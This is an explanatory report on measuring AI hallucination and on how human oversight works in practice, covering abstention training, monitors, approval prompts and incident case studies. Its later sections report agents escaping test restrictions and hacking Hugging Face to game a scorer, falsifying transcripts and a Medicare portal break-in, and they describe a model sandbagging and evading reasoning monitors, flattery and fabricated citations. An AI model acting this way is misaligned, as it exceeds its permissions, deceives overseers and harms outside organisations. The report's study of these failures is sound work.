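The fourth row is the "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as incorrect answers divided by all incorrect, partial and unattempted ones. It measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one. Model A failed to answer 400 questions correctly and gave a false answer to 350 of them, so its rate is 87.5%. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of all its answers that are false, which is 36.8%.

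Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses p points, A scores 600 − 350p and B scores 550 − 150p. They tie when p is 0.25, so A is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model improves. Suppose B learns the right answers to 200 of the 300 questions on which it used to abstain. It now has 750 right answers, 150 wrong answers and 100 abstentions. The number of wrong answers hasn't changed, but the hallucination rate has risen from 33.3% to 60% because those answers are now a larger share of the questions B doesn't get right. Comparisons of hallucination rates should therefore include accuracy.

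Conversely, a model can do well on some hallucination measures by answering nothing. On 1 April 2024 Pinecone, which sells a database for retrieval, announced such a model, Luna, as an April Fools' joke. *Introducing the First Hallucination-Free LLM* (Liberty, 2024) describes Luna as replying to "pretty much all questions" with some version of "I don't know", and gives its usefulness as 0%. Luna's hallucination rate would be zero. It would also score zero on right minus wrong, which Artificial Analysis used as its main score and called the Omniscience Index. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero would have ranked fourth out of 36 models at launch. F1 avoids this problem because a model with no right answers scores zero, the lowest possible F1.

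MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate (1%) on the September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, but its accuracy was far below the top scores. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. For example, a model with no Māori can say so, while one with a little has to work out whether it has enough to answer.

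### What the current scores show

GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. This rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. Artificial Analysis confirms both figures and adds that Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's.

The number of false answers this removes depends on the models' accuracy. If Sol answered 56% of questions correctly and Astra 60%, Sol would be wrong on 0.92 × 44, or about 40% of all questions, and Astra on 0.51 × 40, or about 20%. The proportional reduction depends little on the assumed accuracy. If Sol had answered only 30% correctly, the share of wrong answers would still have fallen by nearly half. Under the first assumption, about three-quarters of the answers Astra gave would be right, compared with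 58% of Sol's. That is a large improvement, and since accuracy also rose, Astra didn't achieve it only by declining questions that Sol would have got right. But a user who relied on every answer would still often be misled.

The whole field has improved. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported when it launched the test in November 2025 that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a hard question correctly. The best score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones, rose from 4.8 at launch to 44 by September 2026. In October, the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and drops those that had become too easy, so newer scores aren't comparable with older ones.

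By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The other figures below follow from the definitions, with small rounding errors.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
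| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |

Fable, like B, knows more, while Carbon, like A, guesses much less. Someone who could check each answer in a minute might reasonably prefer Fable, but someone who couldn't check at all should prefer Carbon.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score wasn't among the top three, which implies that it answered at most about half of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered most of the rest. Over the 3,000 questions, 4% of its failures is still more than 50 false answers.

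The questions are deliberately difficult, so the rates in everyday use should be lower. But the scores don't support a claim that any current system can do without hallucination controls. The models with the lowest rates get them largely by abstaining, which is a control. Every model also receives an instruction in the test prompt that it is better to abstain than to be wrong, so a business that leaves this instruction out of its product shouldn't expect the same results.

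### Retrieval

Retrieval software searches the web or a private collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use them to answer. This can greatly improve accuracy on questions about rare facts. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, while GPT-4o had scored about 38% without search.

SimpleQA suits retrieval unusually well because each question has one short answer, which is usually somewhere on the web. Retrieval fails when the search misses the right document or finds an outdated one, or when the model misreads what it finds. Outside testers have found false answers even in commercial legal research tools built around retrieval.

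A model's own knowledge still matters when it can search. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing, and a badly calibrated model may not search when it should. For example, a model that is confident about a wrong date may not look it up.

When the search finds nothing useful, the system needs to decline to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents to do this with a reward for declining that depends on the question. The researchers estimate the probability that an earlier version of the model answers each question correctly. The basic reward for declining is one minus that probability, so declining earns 0.9 on a question that the model gets right 10% of the time and 0.2 on one that it gets right 80% of the time. A second term adjusts the reward if the model starts to decline too much or too little. The estimate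 requires known answers, so the method can't set these rewards for questions nobody has answered yet.

### Citation checking

A citation checker splits an answer into separate claims and checks whether the passage cited for each one supports it. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but judging whether a passage supports a paraphrase usually takes another model or a person.

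In a 2023 audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check answers written by four AI search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. Today's systems are probably better, but the audit is still a good reason not to trust an answer just because it has many citations.

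The most common weakness is checking the form of a citation instead of its content. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the AI judges that mark submissions against a rubric never see the files that a submission cites. Their instructions, published by Artificial Analysis, are to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", so an invented page reference could pass. NVIDIA trained one of the specialist teachers for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* to cite parts of a document in several formats. This makes the model's claims easier to check, but a model can still attach a well-formatted citation to the wrong claim.

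Even a thorough check establishes only that the source supports the claim. The source may be wrong.

### Detection models

Detection methods estimate whether an answer is false. Some, such as the model behind Vectara's leaderboard, compare the answer with a source text. Others need no source and look for signs of uncertainty in the model. In one of these, semantic entropy, software runs the same question through the model several times and groups the replies by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group. If the replies fall into many groups, the model is probably guessing.

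Farquhar and colleagues tested this in *Nature* in 2024, across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one, the method rated the incorrect answer as more suspicious about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The method measures inconsistency, so it misses errors that the model repeats. If a model has learned the wrong birthday from a popular website, it may give that date ten times out of ten and look certain. Majority voting in training has the same problem, and taking more samples doesn't solve it.

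False alarms are also a problem when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 answers are false, and a detector flags 80% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones. It flags 40 false answers and 95 true ones, so about 70% of its warnings are mistaken. People who handle the warnings may start to ignore them. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more false answers through.

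A developer who uses a detector to filter answers shouldn't use the same detector to measure the result, because it would miss the same errors twice.

### Abstention training

Unlike retrieval and checking, which operate outside the model, abstention training changes the model itself so that it outputs "I don't know" more often when it would otherwise be wrong.

Training with automatic checks tends to increase hallucination, because it usually rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that this reward for guessing explains several findings other researchers had reported separately. In one, reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems increased a model's tendency to hallucinate tools. In another, models with more time to reason got worse at abstaining because they used the time to invent information missing from the question. If this argument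 is right, a developer who replaces human raters with a perfectly accurate answer key may get a model that hallucinates more.

The obvious remedy is to give abstaining its own reward, between the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. *TruthRL* (2025) compared rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining. The negative reward increased hallucination, the positive one made models abstain too often, and zero gave the best balance.

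Rewarding a model for abstaining can greatly reduce its wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it abstained on 41% of questions. It answered the remaining 48.7% correctly. If the model rarely abstained before, it had been getting about 67% right, so it lost roughly 19 right answers per 100 questions while avoiding 22 wrong ones. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses, which matter little, but the loss is still large.

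The same reward failed on a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, which ended up abstaining on every question, probably because abstaining scored higher on average than answering. When the researchers penalised abstention, Granite was right 49.1% of the time and wrong 50.8%. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, Granite averaged slightly less than zero per answer. Unless it could tell which questions it would get right, it scored higher by always abstaining, which earned 0.3 per question. By the same calculation, Qwen averaged about 0.35 per answer, so answering scored higher than abstaining.

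The training had little effect on open-ended questions because the model hardly ever said "I don't know" to begin with, which left almost no examples of abstaining to reward.

*KARL* (2026) examines the "abstention trap", in which a model comes to decline every question. Training of this kind often scores each answer against a group of answers to the same question, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. On a hard question, the group may contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts are wrong and score −1, and 4 are abstentions that score 0. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If the developer lowers the score for abstaining to −0.9, hardly better than a wrong answer, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion and the advantages stay the same. Making the reward smaller therefore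 doesn't weaken the push towards abstention on these questions. KARL instead trains the model in two stages, first letting it explore what it knows and only then teaching it when to abstain.

Once the model abstains in all 16 attempts at a question, it learns nothing further from that question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and presents it as a practical limit on Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors in scoring. The paper's remedy resembles an earlier method in which the model always answers and states its confidence. The model loses points according to the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. A model that is 80% confident loses 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Software can then withhold any answer whose confidence is too low.

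The paper shows that correctness must carry more weight than the Brier score. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly and reports 20% confidence. Its expected score is 0.2 for correctness minus a Brier penalty of 0.16, or 0.04. If the Brier penalty counted double, the total would be −0.12. The model would then score higher by giving an answer sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which scores zero.

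NVIDIA has tried both to teach its models more facts and to teach them to abstain. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it generated questions from statements in Wikipedia articles and tested the data by adding it to the end of pretraining for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA rose from 40.2% to 50.2%. That test measures how well a model recognises facts, not whether it admits ignorance, and its format gives some credit for guessing. The alignment teacher for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* learned to abstain, but NVIDIA changed several other parts of its training at the same time, so the finished model's better factuality-adjusted votes can't be attributed to abstention training alone.

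### Human review

Human review is the oldest control, and its effect depends on who reads the answers and how convincing the errors are. In the 2024 experiment on misleading answers, student reviewers accepted about 30% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained with reinforcement learning and 48% afterward. Reviewers would miss about 44 of Model B's 150 wrong answers at the first rate and about 72 at the second.

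They would also have to read all 700 of Model B's answers, since nobody knows in advance which are wrong. At ten minutes each, the limit in that experiment, this would take 117 hours. Developers therefore often use a detector to decide which answers a person sees. This saves a lot of time, but the reviewer never sees the errors that the detector misses.

### Controls in the model and around it

| Control | Where it operates | What it mainly catches | Usual failure |
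|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Around the model | Facts the model doesn't know | Finds the wrong document, or the model misreads it |
| Citation checking | Around the model | Claims that the source doesn't support | Checks the form only, or trusts a bad source |
| Detection | Usually around the model | Guesses and inconsistent answers | Misses confident errors, raises false alarms |
| Abstention training | In the model | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | Suppresses right answers, or collapses into silence |
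| Human review | Around the model | Errors that the reviewer can recognise | Misses convincing errors, and takes a lot of time |

The second column matters when a vendor claims to need no hallucination controls. The vendor may have removed only its own controls, the citation checker and the human reviewer, and still rely on a model that its developer trained to abstain.

OpenAI also distinguishes between the model and its controls in its safety tests for GPT-6 Astra, although those tests cover harmful requests, not false answers. It tests the model on difficult conversations without system-level safeguards to see how it behaves on its own, and adds classifiers and monitoring when it releases the product. A vendor could similarly measure hallucination rates with the controls on and then off. If the rate hardly changed, the vendor would have some evidence that it could drop the controls for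 the kind of question tested.

The vendor would need to repeat the test after any further training. In the experiments for *KARL*, rewards that distinguished only right from wrong made the model more accurate but stopped it from abstaining. A company that fine-tunes a cautious model this way on its own data could therefore remove the one control it was still relying on and notice only the gain in accuracy.

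## What deployed systems show about human oversight

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it changed the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It saw good test results but did not notice what had become worse, and it withdrew the update within days. Human ratings had helped cause the fault, but only people sensed a problem before release.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward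 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Changing the weights given to each signal can make training favour flattery, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on users' ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and users' ratings 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it trails by 0.2 points, so training favours the flattering answer.

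Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the new model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given it seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and user results and released the model.

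The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new signal had trained the model to give answers people liked. An AI judge can miss an AI labeller's errors for the same reason, but here both sets of judgments came from humans. The expert testers were more useful because they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI had said it should.

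OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, staff monitoring early use and user feedback could see that the model was flattering people, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. They changed its system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of exposure could affect many conversations.

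OpenAI has since promised to block releases over faults such as sycophancy or hallucination, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. That seems right, but how well it works depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. Because the update combined several changes, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fault was due to the ratings.

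### The Hugging Face incident

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the trouble came from a research model that had not been released to customers.

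Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

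This was large-scale reward hacking, and it was pointless. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents already had the answer the scorer required, but kept going because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI also found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

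People at OpenAI had several chances to step in, as the company's technical report shows.

| Date in 2026 | What came to notice | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know what this meant |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't have to stop the test |
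| 5 July | After an outage, another alert led responders to evidence of a serious break-in to an internal service | They took the service offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

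The response on 27 June is the most instructive because the alert worked and the responders found out roughly what was happening, but then judged that it could continue. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later, and OpenAI took another nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

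Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then used other AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It ran an open model on its own computers for this work because commercial models' safeguards blocked the requests and didn't distinguish defenders from attackers. AI did much of the detection and analysis in this case, while people handled the response and reported the attack to the police.

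People probably couldn't have kept up with the agents by reading everything. The agents produced 70,000 messages in about five days, which would take 194 hours to read at ten seconds each. OpenAI had automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI now says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it improved them with hindsight about this incident, so they will probably do less well on the next one.

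Two smaller findings also matter for oversight. Wijk and colleagues report that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents did this to fool the scorer, but people who later review an agent's work rely on the same records. In the second finding, one agent described an action as unauthorised in its reasoning and so held back, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Waiting for approval is therefore a weak safeguard if the system cannot reliably check who gave it.

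The outside investigation has limits. The three researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important beyond what they note. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Most of the missed warnings came earlier, and the researchers were not asked to examine the company's response. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI to learn what staff knew and when.

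### The Australian Medicare portal

Nobody noticed the Australian incident while it was happening. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in another internal test, without the usual safeguards. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company has found no evidence of access to patients' records.

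Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened after the break-in from nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages. During a review of billions of past agent runs, OpenAI's security staff had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. They emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard four days later.

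Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI attributed the second delay to validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and whether anyone had broken the law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models six days after the email, with six examples that didn't include this incident. Under that framework, cases that affect another organisation can take longer to publish.

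A faster monitor would have helped with the first 54 days, but not with the next 29, when people at OpenAI already knew, or with an inbox that staff checked once a day. The review led to a repair, so looking back over old runs is worthwhile, even though it can't stop an agent that finished its work in June.

### Monitors that call for a person

After July, OpenAI made automatic monitoring compulsory for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, the rule covers every use with tools. The process goes roughly like this:

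1. A monitoring system reads the agent's written reasoning and its actions, and looks for signs of cheating, deception, sabotage or attempts to get past safeguards.
2. If it finds something worrying, it notifies researchers and security staff. The goal is to do so within 30 minutes.
3. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
4. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

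OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

The fourth step may be the most important. Under the new rule, the on-call staff would have to justify letting a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The activity they had found was plainly real, so the rule would have required a pause if the system had classed the alert as severe.

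People in these systems handle the few cases that software sends them rather than approving each step, so their usefulness depends on what the software finds. If a monitor flags 90% of serious incidents and staff respond correctly to 80% of those, together they stop 72% of serious incidents. If the monitor flags only 60%, they stop 48%, even though the staff respond just as well as before.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra deliberately did badly without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do when instructed rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no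 sign that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's other tests also point to an improvement. But Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which weakens the evidence from the flags, because some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. Finding out how much would require a check that doesn't depend on written reasoning, such as an audit of what the agent changed on the computer.

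### What users do with approval prompts

In deployed systems, human oversight usually takes the form of asking the user to approve an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs most commands or edits files. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times.

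Many users probably approve requests without reading them, but the approval rate alone can't establish this, because most of a programming agent's requests are harmless. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. One user reads carefully and refuses all 20, along with 50 others she doesn't want. Another refuses 70 at random and so stops one or two of the dangerous ones. Both approve 93% of requests. To distinguish them, a developer would have to plant requests that a careful user ought to refuse.

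Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new users do, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic's interpretation is that they stop checking every action and instead watch for signs of trouble. That may well be a better use of their attention. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it, but she learns very little from a request to run one harmless-looking command. This approach works only if someone is watching and the damage can be undone. If the agent deletes a database that has no backup, interrupting it afterward won't recover the data.

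Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a model approve routine actions and block risky ones. In the company's tests, the model missed about 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. That miss rate is uncomfortable for anyone who gives an agent access to important files. It is unclear whether a tired person would do better, because the 93% figure does not measure how many such actions people miss.

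### When a person makes the result worse

The best summary of older research on people working with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covers 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but statistically significant.

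Whether people and AI did better together depended a lot on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The people who knew birds could presumably tell when the AI was wrong, while those reading hotel reviews couldn't and overruled it in the wrong places.

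A reviewer can correct most of an AI system's errors and still lower its overall accuracy. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of the errors but also changes 90 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. An evaluation of human review therefore has to count both the errors it corrects and the errors it introduces.

Most of these experiments involved choosing between fixed options, and almost all of the AI systems are out of date. The combination did better on the few tasks that involved creating something, such as text. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it. The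 doctors with access had better answers available and often didn't use them, which shows that people can also trust AI too little.

Trusting an automated system too much is known as automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made some suggestions wrong on purpose.

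| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists caught more of the planted errors, but even the best group missed more than half, although a qualified doctor looked at every image. The study was small, and radiologists who know they are in an experiment may behave differently with a real patient. Still, a more recent trial in Pakistan found a similar effect with language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors trained in AI some recommendations that contained deliberate errors. These doctors' diagnostic scores were about 14 points lower than those of doctors who saw only correct recommendations.

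Long use of AI may also weaken the skills a supervisor needs. At four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop, but the result is worrying for any plan in which people take over when the machine fails.

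People and AI can work well together in medicine. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. Compared with the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram, this approach reduced their reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers. The software allocated the radiologists' attention, but they still read the images, so the trial supports changing people's role more than removing them.

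### False citations in court

False citations from chatbots keep reaching judges, even though legal filings should offer ideal conditions for human review. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists, and whoever signs the document is responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. By late 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions from around the world that dealt with such invented material.

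Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily prevent AI errors from getting through. In a 2025 insurance case in California, two law firms worked on a brief in which about nine of the 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. A lawyer at one firm had used AI to draft an outline, and the other firm put the material into the brief without checking it. The retired judge overseeing the dispute discovered the errors when he looked up the authorities, which he had found persuasive. In another case that year, Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to format a citation, and Claude gave the wrong title and authors. The lawyers checked their citations by hand but missed the error.

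Consultants have had the same trouble. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists a $439,000 report that Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. Academics found that it cited works that don't exist, and Deloitte issued a corrected version and a partial refund.

In these cases, the person who caught the error often had a reason to doubt the document, or at least no reason to trust it. An opposing lawyer gains from finding an invented case, whereas the lawyer who signs the brief mostly wants to finish it.

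Asking whether there was "a human in the loop" is therefore too simple. The lawyers could easily have caught the false citations but didn't look. The radiologists looked but were swayed by the suggestion, and might have done better if they had recorded their own opinion first. The on-call staff at OpenAI saw the problem but needed a clearer rule about when to stop. The Medicare case had no human reviewer. Adding a person would have helped in the Medicare case, but perhaps in none of the others.

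### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some kinds of biometric identification, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

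Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions, policing and border control, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't covered just because it makes things up, and an internal security test wouldn't be covered either.

Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved its start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Even then, the law won't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could satisfy much of Article 14 with training and a stop button, and still have reviewers who perform like the radiologists in the experiment.

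### What incident reports leave out

Incidents are good evidence that something can happen but poor evidence of how often it does, because nobody publishes a comparable count of the times when nothing went wrong. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched in those tests, and the several hundred court decisions came from courts that receive millions of filings. A company with one serious incident in a million agent runs may have very good oversight or may just have been lucky, depending on how many of those runs gave the agent an opportunity to do harm.

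The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. When a tester persuades a company to drop a bad update, it usually doesn't make the news, so public reports understate what human oversight achieves. Failures that nobody detects are missing too. The Medicare break-in might still be undetected if OpenAI hadn't reviewed old runs. A developer that never looks for failures will have fewer recorded incidents than one that does, so counting incidents per company could penalize the companies with the best monitoring.

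OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later found that their tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that customers get. The incident is therefore a poor estimate of the danger from the product, but a better guide to the danger inside the laboratory, where the least restricted models run and outsiders see the least.

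The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a proper investigation should identify which safeguards were active, trace how the agents' reasoning developed, look for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A record of every alert, including false alarms, showing who saw it and what they decided, would also be useful.

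## How vendor claims are tested

Few customers can investigate an AI product the way METR investigated OpenAI's agents. A hospital or law firm usually has only a trial account and the vendor's sales page, whose claims are often too vague to disprove. "Does not hallucinate" could mean that a product never states a falsehood, that it seldom does, or only that its links lead to real documents. Testers therefore start by restating the claim so that some result could contradict it.

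| Claim | Precise version | Evidence that would support it | What vendors usually offer | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trained without human feedback" | No human judgments of outputs shaped the model or its ancestors, and it performs as well as a version that had them | The origin of the base model, teachers, reward models, rubrics and test labels; a comparison with and without human data at equal compute | "No RLHF", plus benchmark scores | Older models may have passed on human preferences, and nobody trained the other version |
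| "Needs no human oversight" | On named tasks with named permissions, a competent reviewer would not prevent a meaningful amount of harm | A trial of the system alone and with a reviewer, including planted errors | Success rates and customer testimonials | Success rates hide rare, serious failures |
| "Does not hallucinate" | On named kinds of question, fewer than a stated share of answers contain a false or unsupported statement | Blind expert checks of a random sample, with abstentions counted and an upper limit on the rate | A very low rate without a definition, or links to real sources | The definition, the sample and the checker are all unknown |

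### Claims about training and oversight

To check a claim about training, someone has to find out where the judgments came from at five points:

- the base model, whose training text may include answers from assistants trained with RLHF
- any teacher whose outputs or probabilities the model learned to imitate
- the reward models and AI judges that scored its answers
- the rubrics, and the reference answers behind them
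- the labels that the developer used to choose between versions and to test the finished model.

A developer can describe its own work honestly and still be wrong about the first two, because it may not know how other companies trained the models it drew on.

Even proof that no human data entered through earlier models wouldn't show whether leaving people out made the model worse. To test that, the developer has to train two versions from the same base model, one with human data and one without, using the same amount of computation for each. The total should include the computation used to generate AI labels, since otherwise the version without human data gets extra computation that might explain its score.

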